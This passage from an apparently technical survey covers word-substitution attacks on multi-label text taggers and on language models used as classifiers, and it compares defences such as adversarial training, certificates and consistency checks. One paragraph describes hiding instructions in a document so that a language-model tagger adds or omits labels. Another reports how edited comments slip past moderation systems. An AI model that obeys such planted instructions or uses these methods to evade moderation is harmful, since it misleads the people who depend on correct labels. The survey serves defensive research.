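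Any increase in injection on AmazonCat-13K might be small, since P@5 barely changed there, but P@5 is weak evidence about rare labels because they take up few of the places on an average list. Injection into arbitrary products succeeded in fewer than 2% of attacks against the normal taggers. An increase to 5% or 10% for rare targets would be serious, yet it might not noticeably change P@5.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who might attack. A library that worries about losing its most specific subject headings would probably accept it. A shop whose sellers want to get into small categories with little competition might not, because reweighting moves those labels closer to being predicted. Testing this would be simple, since the existing injection attack would only have to be run against the reweighted taggers, with separate results for rare and common target labels.

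### Evidence since 2022

Qaraei's 2024 thesis, *Efficient and Robust Algorithms for Extreme Multilabel Classification*, collects four publications, of which only the 2022 journal article deals with attacks. The thesis abstract repeats that article's conclusion that reweighting makes infrequent classes significantly more robust, but the thesis does not independently replicate the result.

*Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2025) extends the correction for missing labels to losses that don't split into a separate term for each label. In its experiments, the correction significantly changed the balance between bias and variance, and may require stronger regularisation, meaning stricter limits on how closely a model fits its training data. This finding concerns accuracy, but it could also matter for robustness. When a rare label has only one training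 document, weighting it heavily encourages a network to fit that document's exact wording. The label could then score highly but still depend on a single word.

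## Attacks that see only the returned labels, 2023 to 2026

Qaraei and Babbar's search compares label scores after every masked word and every candidate replacement. With label-only access, an attacker learns only whether the target is still on the list. In the invented tent listing, masking "waterproof" lowers the score of *camping* from 0.62 to 0.55, but the label stays in the top five, so the attacker sees no change. Masking "tent" removes *camping* from the list, so the attacker can easily identify that word. But if the listing contained "tent" twice, masking either one might leave the list unchanged, and the attacker couldn't tell which words matter.

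HQA-Attack, a method for attacking single-label classifiers without seeing scores, replaces words at random until the label changes, then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong. It could be adapted to suppression by checking whether *camping* has disappeared from the returned labels. It suits injection poorly because random replacements would almost never add a chosen wrong label, so the attacker would have to start from a text that already has it.

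Another option is to imitate the tagger with a model of one's own and run the search on that.

### The Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, take this approach. "Dynamic outputs" means that the number of labels varies from text to text, or that a language model may answer with a label that isn't among the choices in its prompt. Their method, the Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack (TDOA), works as follows:

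1. Send 50 texts to the tagger and record the labels it returns.
2. Turn each text and its labels into vectors with a pretrained language model (T5), and join the two vectors.
3. Sort the 50 joined vectors into three clusters.
4. Train a surrogate, a classifier that predicts a text's cluster from its words.
5. For the text under attack, find the farthest cluster, the one whose average text vector has the lowest cosine similarity to the text's own vector.
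6. Delete each word in turn and rank the words by how much the surrogate's probability for the farthest cluster rises.
7. Go down the ranking and replace each word with the synonym that raises this probability the most. Stop when the surrogate predicts a different cluster, or when the similarity to the original text falls to 0.94.
8. Send the edited text to the real tagger.

With S for the text and S∖w for the text without word w, the priority of a word in step 6 is

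$$PS_w = P(\text{farthest} \mid S \setminus w) - P(\text{farthest} \mid S)$$

Qaraei and Babbar's injection formula has the same form but uses the target label instead of the cluster and the tagger instead of the surrogate. The surrogate runs on the attacker's computer, so steps 5 to 7 require no queries to the tagger, whereas a score-based search can require hundreds per document.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the text is "Mike hate this awful food." and the surrogate gives the farthest cluster a probability of 0.06. Deleting "hate" or "awful" raises that probability the most, so the attack starts with those words and replaces "hate" with "abhor".

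The clusters are meant to capture broad categories such as positive and negative emotion. A tagger might return *joy*, *surprise* and *love* for one happy text and only *joy* for another, but both texts are positive. An edit that moves a text out of the positive cluster should remove several labels at once. The attack therefore tries to remove as many of the returned labels as it can, without targeting a particular one.

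### What LI-ASR counts

Wang and colleagues measure this with LI-ASR, which they expand as "label inconsistency attack success rate" in one place and "label intersection attack success rate" in another. If Yᵢ is the set of labels that the tagger returns for text i and Yᵢ′ the set it returns after the edit, then for n texts

$$\text{LI-ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|Y_i \cap Y_i'|}{|Y_i|}$$

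This is the average share of the original labels that disappear. Suppose the tagger returns *joy*, *surprise* and *love* for a text:

| Labels after the edit | Labels removed | Labels added | LI-ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *joy* | 2 | 0 | 67 |
| *anger* | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| *joy*, *surprise*, *love*, *anger*, *fear* | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last edit adds two wrong labels but scores zero, so LI-ASR can't measure injection. Dividing by the number of distinct labels in both sets combined, instead of the number in the original set, would also count additions and give that edit 40%. LI-ASR also uses the tagger's own output as its reference, so removing a label the tagger had wrongly assigned counts as a success.

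LI-ASR isn't comparable with the success rates for suppression. An attack that removes only the target label from a top-5 list succeeds completely at suppression, but its LI-ASR is only 20%. Qaraei and Babbar's successful suppressions also displaced an average of 0.48 to 0.94 labels from the other four, which would make their LI-ASR about 30% to 39%.

### Results on emotion taggers

Wang and colleagues attacked three taggers, built on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on GoEmotions, a dataset with 27 emotions and a neutral category. The attacked texts came from two other datasets, Emotion (Twitter messages) and SST-5 (film reviews). The table gives LI-ASR in per cent. "Best of five" means the attacker sends five edited versions of each text and keeps the most successful.

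| Texts and tagger | Best rival with label-only access | Best rival with scores or gradients | TDOA, one candidate | TDOA, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, BERT | 24.9 | 34.1 | 42.3 | 67.3 |
| Emotion, DistilBERT | 24.9 | 39.0 | 52.9 | 76.3 |
| Emotion, RoBERTa | 28.2 | 33.7 | 41.6 | 66.2 |
| SST-5, BERT | 19.8 | 28.3 | 32.1 | 50.8 |
| SST-5, DistilBERT | 24.5 | 37.6 | 46.1 | 69.7 |
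| SST-5, RoBERTa | 22.2 | 28.4 | 29.3 | 43.3 |

With one candidate, TDOA removed 29% to 53% of the original labels. It did better in every row than attacks with access to scores or gradients, even though it had less information, probably because the other attacks were designed for a different goal. According to Wang and colleagues, existing attacks stop changing words once the highest-scoring label changes, when the other labels may still be in place. The comparison shows that such attacks are poorly suited to multi-label output, but not that scores are of little use to an attacker.

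The count of one query per text excludes the 50 queries in step 1. The rival label-only attacks averaged between 9 and 23 queries per text. For six or more texts, TDOA uses fewer queries in total than a rival that needs ten per text. Someone who wants to change the labels of one product page would need 51 queries, as well as other texts to train the surrogate.

The edited texts stayed close to the originals, with average similarities of 0.96 to 0.98, but Wang and colleagues do not report asking people whether the original emotions still applied. Replacing "hate" with "abhor" plainly keeps the emotion, but a milder synonym might change it.

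Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o paraphrase each edited text before tagging, which reduced the LI-ASR for one candidate to between 20% and 33%. Paraphrasing can also change the labels of an unedited text, and without a figure for how often this happens, it is unclear how much of the remaining loss comes from the attack.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

The same attack also worked against language models that chose one label from a list in the prompt. The tests used Emotion, which has six labels, and SST-5, which has five grades from very negative to very positive. An attack counted as successful if it changed the model's answer.

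| Model and texts | TDOA, one candidate (%) | TDOA, best of five (%) | CE Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3 | 75.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o, SST-5 | 32.0 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4.1, SST-5 | 50.8 | 80.7 | 66.8 |

With one candidate, the average was 45.53% on Emotion and 41.41% on SST-5. If the five candidates succeeded independently, a 40.8% success rate with one would rise to 93% with five. The actual rate was 63.7%, so the candidates tend to fail on the same texts, which limits the benefit of sending more.

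CE Attack (short for "confidence elicitation") asks the language model how sure it is and uses the answer as a substitute for a score. With 12 to 17 queries per text, it did better than a single TDOA candidate on both models. Hiding scores therefore gives little protection when an attacker can write the prompt, but a seller who can edit only the product description can't ask the model how sure it is.

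Any change in a model's answer counts as a success, even from "negative" to "very negative". A change from *joy* to "happy" also counts, because the models can answer with words outside the list. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, and Wang and colleagues report no control in which a model labels the unedited text twice. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the success rates may not hold for current systems.

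### From three clusters to thousands of labels

TDOA may not work for the reason Wang and colleagues give. They tried several ways of turning texts and labels into vectors, and all performed about equally well, even one-hot encoding, which carries no information about similarity of meaning. If the clusters had to capture broad emotional categories, the encoding would probably matter. The surrogate also gets very little training. Training on fifty texts in batches of 32 updates its weights twice per pass through the data, or six times over the three passes in the published settings.

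Replacing the surrogate with another GoEmotions tagger lowered the average LI-ASR by 26 points, so something about the surrogate does help. Aiming at the farthest cluster, instead of accepting any other cluster, raised the average by about seven points. Using more clusters also removed more labels, and the average LI-ASR was 36% with two clusters, 41% with three and 47% with four. But similarity to the original text fell from 0.976 to 0.947, so part of the effect may come from larger edits. A control that replaced the same number of randomly chosen words with synonyms would show how much the surrogate contributes.

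Three clusters would be far too coarse for XMTC. If they divided the 13,330 labels of AmazonCat-13K evenly, each would hold more than 4,400, and *camping* would probably share a cluster with most other outdoor goods. An attack would have to make a tent listing look like a different kind of product to move it into another cluster, but a much smaller edit can remove *camping* from the returned labels.

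An attacker with a target label could instead train the surrogate to predict whether the tagger returns that label. Collecting examples of the label through random queries would be slow, because the average AmazonCat-13K label applies to about one product in 2,600. But a shop displays its categories, so a seller can copy the descriptions of products already filed under *camping* without querying the tagger. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a surrogate. Eisenhofer and colleagues' substitute models for reviewer assignment suggest that it could work, although their attack relied on large amounts of hidden text.

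### Raising some labels and lowering others

Work on toxicity detectors has produced a more flexible way to specify which labels should change. Bespalov and colleagues presented an attack called ToxicTrap at the ACL conference in 2023, and described it as the first on multi-label text classifiers. The 2020 attack on ICD-9 coding and Qaraei and Babbar's 2021 preprint both came earlier. ToxicTrap needs the detector's scores. Its attacker names a set T of labels to raise and a set N of labels to lower, and the search tries to increase

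$$\text{goal}(x) = \sum_{l \in T} s_l(x) + \sum_{l \in N} \left(1 - s_l(x)\right)$$

where s is a label's score for text x. The attack succeeds when every label in T scores above 0.5 and every label in N scores below 0.5. With *camping* as the only label in N and nothing in T, the goal is the same as in suppression, except that the label has to fall below a fixed score instead of out of the top five. With *canoeing* alone in T, it becomes injection.

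When an attack targets several labels, adding up their scores can make it miss a successful edit. Suppose the attacker wants to raise *benign* and lower *insult* and *obscene*. One edit gives these labels scores of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.05, and another gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45. Only the second succeeds, but its goal value is 1.65, lower than the first edit's 1.70. In the published pseudocode, the attack checks for success only when an edit improves on the best value so far, so if it tried the edits in this order, it would miss the successful one.

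This weakness hardly mattered in the experiments. Against a detector with six labels, ToxicTrap had to raise *benign* and lower all five toxic labels. It succeeded on 98.75% of toxic comments with about 49 queries each, and it changed 7% of the words by replacing them with synonyms or altering their characters. A beam search raised the success rate to 99.54% but used 756 queries. When Bespalov and colleagues allowed only BERT's suggestions as replacements, as in the XMTC attack, the success rate was 92.73%.

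QData's *TextAttack-Multilabel* makes the method available as software. It extends the toolkit that Morris, Lifland and colleagues introduced in *TextAttack* (2020), which builds an attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of permitted word changes, a search method and constraints on the edited text. The extension supplies the multi-label goal and lets users raise the scores of some toxicity labels and lower those of others in one attack. Adapting it to XMTC would mainly require replacing the 0.5 threshold with a label's rank.

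In toxicity detection, too, adding a wrong label seems harder than removing a correct one. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) ran 25 variants of ToxicTrap and other attacks in both directions. This produced 936,742 edited toxic comments that were classified as benign, but only 102,667 edited benign comments that were classified as toxic, even though the data contain far more benign comments than toxic ones. The paper gives no success rates for making benign comments look toxic, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

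Human raters found that 88.53% of a sample of the edited toxic comments were still toxic. The rest, more than one in ten, looked like successful attacks but were not errors by the detector. In one of these, the attack turned a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into praise for "capable geeks".

Zhu and colleagues then filtered out most of the bad edits and sent the rest to four moderation systems that had played no part in the search. An attacker can do this without seeing any scores or even labels in advance. These are the results for edited comments from Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia discussion comments:

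| System | Edited toxic comments missed (%) | Edited benign comments flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| detoxify | 36.20 | 81.27 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.68 | 33.40 |
| Llama Guard | 77.22 | 3.49 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.94 | 60.30 |

Llama Guard missed the most toxic comments and flagged the fewest benign ones, while NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest toxic comments but flagged most of the benign ones. These rates evidently depend on how readily a system flags any comment, as well as on how well it resists edits. The systems would have missed some of the toxic comments even without the edits, although Zhu and colleagues report that the edits increased the share missed.

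### Label descriptions and language-model taggers

None of these attacks targets a tagger that matches documents to label descriptions. Such a tagger turns the document and a short description of every label into vectors, then returns the labels whose vectors are closest to the document's. If the descriptions and the encoder are public, hiding the scores doesn't help, because an attacker can calculate them. The descriptions also contain words that support each label, information that Qaraei and Babbar's injection attack lacked. Hsieh and colleagues' attack on reviewer-assignment software, which also compares two texts, is the nearest evidence, and it suggests that injection could succeed fairly often.

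The language models in Wang and colleagues' tests chose among five or six labels. When there are thousands of labels, a common design first retrieves a shortlist and then has the model choose from it. Suppressing a label would then require fooling only one of the two stages, because the model can't choose a label that isn't on the shortlist, but injecting one would require fooling both. This is an inference from the design that neither TDOA nor ToxicTrap tests.

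Language models already work with very large label sets in medical coding, but there seems to be no published attack on a medical coding model from 2025 or 2026. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security and privacy risks in healthcare AI, describes a typo-based attack on ICD codes, probably Raja and Tuwani's. The closest recent evidence concerns ordinary variation in wording. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on all 74,260 ICD-10 codes and their official descriptions. The models then matched at least 97% of the standard descriptions to the right code. The table shows how they did on altered descriptions, before and after further training on examples of such changes.

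| Change to the description | Llama-3.2-1B, correct code before / after (%) | GPT-4o mini, correct code before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different word order | 36.19 / 87.51 | 61.30 / 85.02 |
| Typos | 58.43 / 94.18 | 83.84 / 93.98 |
| Abbreviations | 93.80 / 96.59 | 93.06 / 95.57 |

Reordering the words made the smaller model miss nearly two-thirds of the codes it had just learned. Further training corrected most of these errors, and Hou and colleagues tested it on codes that didn't appear in the extra examples. But these changes weren't chosen to cause errors. An attacker would look for the typo that most disrupts the prediction of a particular code, so 94% probably overstates accuracy under attack. The inputs were also single diagnoses. On full clinical notes, the Llama model's first code was right 69.20% of the time.

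Newer coders may reveal more than their labels. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) evaluates a fine-tuned Llama model partly on whether it can locate the evidence for each code in the note. This evidence helps a human reviewer check the code, but it would also show an attacker which words to change, and the attacker wouldn't need scores or masking. *LearnActCoder* (2026) uses an agent that keeps a memory of past errors, so an edit that works today might fail after the agent has learned from a correction.

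An attacker can also target a language-model tagger by hiding an instruction in the document. The model receives the document as part of its prompt and may treat a sentence in it as a command to add or omit a label. The instruction could name any label, however rare, without changing the original words. The attacker doesn't need to rank words by importance or find synonyms, and a similarity check on a long text would probably miss the added sentence. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports cases in which manipulated models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, so instructions can seriously affect medical output, but the paper doesn't study tagging. AttentionXML and APLC-XLNet don't follow instructions, so a hidden sentence would affect them only through the words it contains.

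## Other defences: adversarial training, certificates and consistency checks

Reweighted losses are meant to protect only rare labels, and many attacks on those labels probably still succeed. Researchers have developed other defences for images and single-label texts, but no one seems to have published a test of any of them against word substitutions on a tagger with thousands of labels.

### Adversarial training

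In adversarial training, the developer runs the attack on training documents, gives each edited text the same labels as the original, and trains the tagger on both. Edits become less effective as the tagger changes, so the developer has to keep making new ones. The defence targets the attack that produced the edits, so a tagger trained against suppression could remain vulnerable to injection.

Qaraei and Babbar left adversarial training of XMTC models for future work because of the computation it requires. They point to the repeated runs of BERT for each document, but the attack calls the tagger far more often. On AmazonCat-13K, with 50 candidates per word, a successful suppression takes about 500 calls to the tagger, half of them to rank the words, but only five runs of BERT. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three calls, since it has one forward pass and a backward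 pass that takes roughly twice as long. One edited document therefore takes as much computation as about 170 training steps. Covering all five labels of a product would take about 1,500 calls, because the ranking calls return every label's score and so need to be made only once.

Editing each of the 1.19 million training documents once takes about 590 million calls. At an illustrative speed of 1,000 texts a second, one round would take about a week. Wikipedia-31K has only 14,146 training documents, so a round would take less than eight hours even at 1,900 calls per document. The objection is therefore much stronger for the larger dataset.

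Attacks can take far longer in practice. Raja and Tuwani needed 8 to 16 hours to attack 1,725 hospital summaries on one Tesla K80, an old graphics processor. At that rate, attacking AmazonCat-13K would take between eight and fifteen months, although their attack and model were different.

A developer could save most of this by attacking only documents with rare labels. If 6,000 labels had ten documents each, that would mean attacking at most 60,000 documents, or 5% of the AmazonCat-13K training set.

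Adversarial training can also teach the tagger wrong labels. If an edit turns a tent listing into a description of a jacket and the label *camping* stays attached, the tagger learns to label jackets as camping equipment. Qaraei and Babbar cite two 2021 studies of image classifiers in which adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between common and rare classes, on both ordinary and attacked images. The same could happen with common and rare labels in text.

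Adversarial training helps on single-label text. *destroR* tested it on five language models that classify Bangla texts as positive, negative or neutral. Training on combined examples from all the attack families lowered the success rate of every attack. The defender knew those attacks in advance, so the result doesn't show how well the training would protect against a new one.

Faster methods use gradients to make the training examples. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) evaluates one of them, ATFL, on a BiLSTM that sorts questions into ten topics. Under PWWS, a synonym attack, accuracy was 61.7% with ATFL and 12.2% without it. Accuracy on unedited questions fell only slightly, from 74.7% to 73.6%. Bouri and Saoud say that even the fast methods take significantly longer than ordinary training.

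### Robust training without edited documents

A developer can also train for robustness without editing any text, by adding an input-gradient penalty to the loss. The penalty grows when small changes in the input vectors would change the output sharply. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) predicted that smoother gradients would make a model easier to interpret and harder to attack, and its experiments supported this. The penalised models also kept more of their accuracy on adversarial examples made for other models. This is a useful check because a defence can defeat a gradient attack on the model itself merely by making the gradients uninformative.

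Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, applied adversarial robustness training to automated medical coding. They showed that it made the evidence for each code more plausible, but not that it made the model more resistant to word edits. Combined with a new explanation method, AttInGrad, the training matched or beat an approach that needs people to mark the evidence by hand. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a later study of the same task, says that this line of work evaluates two properties of explanations, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if a person would accept the highlighted words as evidence, and faithful if the model relied on them.

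Better evidence could still matter for security. The trim-kit listing lost its label when "acute" replaced "Sharp", even though "Sharp" is weak evidence of a trim kit. If a tagger relied only on words that a person would accept as evidence, an attacker would have to remove those words, and dropping the label might then be correct. Testing this would require running the suppression attack on the robustly trained coders and asking annotators whether each code still applied.

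### A guarantee from random noise

A certificate proves that any attack will fail if it changes the input by no more than a stated amount, a guarantee that adversarial training does not give. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) provided the first certificate for several labels at once, applying randomised smoothing to images.

MultiGuard makes 1,000 copies of an image and adds different random noise to each. An ordinary classifier returns a few labels for each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the k labels that appear most often. A small deliberate change to the image can shift these frequencies by only a limited amount, because the random noise largely masks it.

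Let L(x) be a chosen set of labels, usually the true ones, and gₖ the smoothed classifier's top-k list. The guarantee is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le R} \left| L(x) \cap g_k(x+\delta) \right| \ge e$$

At least e of the chosen labels stay on the list if the attacker's change δ has an overall size of at most R. The frequencies come from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a set confidence, which was 99.9% in the experiments.

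Jia and colleagues tested 500 images from each of three collections with 20, 80 and 81 labels. On the 20-label collection, with R = 0.5 and three labels returned, their certificate guaranteed an average of 66.4% of an image's true labels, compared with 51.6% for an earlier certificate that considers each label separately. Considering the labels jointly helps because an attacker may be able to remove either of two labels but not both.

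For suppression, though, it matters which label survives. A guarantee that four of five categories will stay is no comfort to a seller who needs *camping*. The defender can instead let L(x) contain only *camping*, and a sufficient condition for keeping it is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q) > \frac{2R}{\sigma}$$

Here p is a lower bound on how often the target label appears across the noisy copies, and q is an upper bound on how often the kth-ranked of the other labels appears. The noise has standard deviation σ, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the left-hand side is 2.56, and with σ = 0.5 the guarantee covers changes up to 0.64. If p is 0.55 and q is 0.45, it covers changes only up to 0.06. A rare label that barely makes the top five would get almost no protection.

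To guard against injection, the defender can let L(x) be the whole returned list and require e = k. If all five labels must stay, no new one can enter, but this is a much stricter requirement than protecting one label.

A large number of labels is only a modest obstacle. To keep the overall confidence at 99.9%, the method needs more conservative bounds when there are more labels. For a label that appears in all 1,000 copies, the lower bound on its probability is 0.990 with 20 labels and 0.984 with 13,330. If the competing labels never appear, the largest change that the guarantee can cover is about 8% smaller with 13,330 labels than with 20. The 1,000 calls per document are a bigger obstacle, since the defender would call the tagger about twice as often as the attacker does.

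### From pixels to words

MultiGuard limits the size of a change, which doesn't suit text because replacing a word makes a large change in one place. A certificate for text should instead limit the number of replaced words, and the random noise has to act on words too.

One way is to hide most of the words at random in each copy. Suppose each copy of a 247-word product text keeps 25 words, and the attacker replaces five. Then 58% of the copies keep none of the replaced words, so the edit doesn't change them. The share of copies in which a label appears can therefore change by at most 42 percentage points. A label that appears in 95% of the copies stays in the top five if no more than four other labels appear in more than 5%. Even the worst edit would leave that label at 53% and raise each label that started at 5% or less to at most 47%.

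This method has a serious drawback for the labels that most need protection, which are those that depend on one word. The noise that limits an attacker's influence also hides that word in most copies. If "sensor" is the only evidence for *motion-activated switches*, only about 10% of the copies contain any evidence for that label. The label might still make the list, but no certificate could protect it against five replacements.

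Results for smoothing methods on single-label text vary widely. Bouri and Saoud compared several on film reviews, using BERT as the classifier and TextFooler as the attack. Accuracy under attack was 10.3% with no defence, 9.5% with SAFER, 22.0% with RanMASK and 84.4% with Text-CRS.

### Bounds on sensitivity

Bouri and Saoud's own defence limits how strongly a model can react to its input. They calculate a growth bound matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the effect of input number j on output number i, for every permitted input. If an edit changes the inputs by δ, then

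$$\left| F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x) \right| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j|$$

Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the sum of all the entries, because smaller entries limit how much any replacement can change the output. These results are for a BiLSTM, the type of network used in AttentionXML. Interval bound propagation, an older certified method, traces the whole range of possible word vectors through the network.

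| Defence | Film reviews (2 classes), unedited / under PWWS (%) | Questions (10 topics), unedited / under PWWS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 / 0.2 | 74.7 / 12.2 |
| Interval bound propagation | 77.6 / 67.5 | 54.3 / 47.3 |
| Growth bound matrix | 89.6 / 76.8 | 73.0 / 67.0 |

The growth bound matrix kept accuracy on unedited text almost unchanged, while interval bound propagation lowered it by 20 points on the topic questions. Training with the growth bound matrix took 25 seconds per pass through the film reviews instead of nearly five minutes. With BERT, accuracy on film reviews under TextFooler attack reached 90.6%, 1.5 points below that on unedited reviews.

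These are strong results, but they show that particular searches failed, which is weaker than a proof. Bouri and Saoud also report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on film reviews, 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. Both numbers match their BiLSTM results under one search attack, particle swarm optimisation, where accuracy was 84.3% with their defence and 67.6% with interval bound propagation. The "certified" figure may therefore be the share of reviews still classified correctly after that attack. Low sensitivity also makes it harder to find which words matter through search, so edits built on an undefended model would be a valuable test.

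The matrix for a BiLSTM covers only its internal state, so adding the same penalty to AttentionXML should take about as much computation with 13,330 labels as with ten. Proving that a label stays in the top five would take more work, because it would require tracking the bound through the whole text and the label-specific attention, then showing that at most four other labels could rank above the target.

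The permitted replacements are a larger problem. Bouri and Saoud note that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, which they call unrealistic. The XMTC attack accepts any word that BERT suggests, and few of those are synonyms. A certificate that covers the synonyms of "sensor" would not cover replacing it with "camera". Bouri and Saoud's own method covers only replacements, so an attacker could get round its guarantee by adding or deleting a word.

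### Checking the labels against each other

A defender can also check the predicted labels for signs of an attack. For example, a classifier that finds a car in a picture but no vehicle has made a mistake. In 2020 Melacci and colleagues used known relations between classes to detect adversarial examples in this way. They also showed that an attacker who accounts for the same relations can break the defence, as Jia and colleagues point out.

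Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, developed such an attack for images. It uses a graph of broader and narrower labels, built from WordNet or taken from the dataset. When it removes *vehicle*, it also removes narrower labels such as *car*, except those that another broader label still supports. It then removes any broader label that has no other narrower label left. Together, these labels form a small set that can change without leaving a contradiction.

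The attack then has to change this set without disturbing anything else. Adding a loss that holds all the other labels fixed works badly, because related labels respond to the same features and the two goals pull the image in opposite directions. Mahmood and Elhamifar instead take the gradient g of the loss on the other labels and remove its direction from each step, by multiplying the step by

$$P = I - \frac{g g^{\top}}{\|g\|^2}$$

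The table shows results for one target label and one of their three classifiers. In each cell, the first number is the share of images on which the attack changed the target label, and the second is the share on which it also left the set of labels consistent.

| Attack | PASCAL VOC (%) | NUS-WIDE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the target, ignores other labels | 100.0 / 75.5 | 99.7 / 43.5 |
| Changes the target, holds other labels fixed | 99.9 / 68.9 | 96.4 / 27.4 |
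| Changes related labels too | 100.0 / 99.4 | 99.2 / 95.8 |

On NUS-WIDE, a consistency check would catch more than half of the successful attacks that ignore other labels, but only about 3% of those that also change related labels. Attacks that hold the other labels fixed are the easiest to catch, although they seem the most discreet.

Unlike most work on these defences, the study includes a label set of XMTC size, the 9,600 labels in OpenImages. With one target, the attack changed an average of 0.32% of the unrelated labels, which is still about 30 labels. The attack needs gradient access and continuous pixels, so it can't be applied directly to words. Qaraei and Babbar targeted only one label in each attack, but they suggest extending the attacks to several, which would let an attacker suppress *canoeing* and *kayaking* together.

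Medical codes suit consistency checks because many of them go together by definition. In one of Raja and Tuwani's examples, 20 typos removed the code for a coronary bypass from the top five but left the code for the artificial circulation used during open-heart surgery. A simple rule could flag any patient who has the circulation code but no code for an operation.

AmazonCat-13K and Wikipedia-31K are much less suitable. The tagger receives their labels as a flat list, and WordNet is unlikely to connect *selinux* or *trim kits* to anything useful. A defender could learn relations from the human tags instead, but those are incomplete. Suppose every product under *canoeing* also belongs under *water sports*, but human taggers record *water sports* for only half of these products. Half of the *canoeing* products would then break the rule before any attack, and a tagger trained on them would learn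 to break it too.

The short list also causes false alarms. Before the attack on the Gregg shorthand article, the top five included *wikipedia* but not *wiki*, although both are true tags. A rule requiring these two common tags to appear together would have flagged the unedited article. Checking the scores of all labels instead of only the top five would avoid some of these alarms.

Even with perfect tags, a consistency check can easily miss the suppression of a specific label. It can detect that *water sports* is missing from a canoe's labels because *canoeing* implies it, but if *canoeing* is missing, the remaining labels could plausibly describe other water-sports equipment. The suppression attack works best on rare labels, which are often the specific ones, so this defence would be least effective for them.

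### Spelling correction, query limits and hidden scores

Simpler measures can block particular attacks before a text reaches the tagger. Spelling correction addresses typos such as "tacheostomy", but Bouri and Saoud describe spelling and grammar checkers as ineffective against word-level attacks. Converting every text to lower case would undo the edit from "mat" to "Mat" that removed the label *chair mats*, though the tagger would also need to be trained on lower-case text.

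Correction is harder in hospitals, where hurried notes are full of real typos and non-standard abbreviations that a corrector might change into the wrong word. Raja and Tuwani warn that splitting unknown words into known pieces, as BERT does, also fails on typos. They suggest using an unknown word's context to help match it to a similar known word, but they didn't test this.

Limiting queries slows attacks that search by trial and error. At a limit of 100 texts a day, the 500 queries for one AmazonCat-13K product would take five days, or less if the attacker opened several accounts. The same limit would hardly slow the Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack, which needs only about 51 queries for a first text. It would not stop someone who builds the edits on a substitute model and submits only the finished text.

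Withholding scores helps against searches like Qaraei and Babbar's and should hinder injection most, but label-only attacks can still remove labels. It also makes the tagger less useful to honest users, since a librarian reviewing suggested subject headings would no longer see which ones had low confidence.
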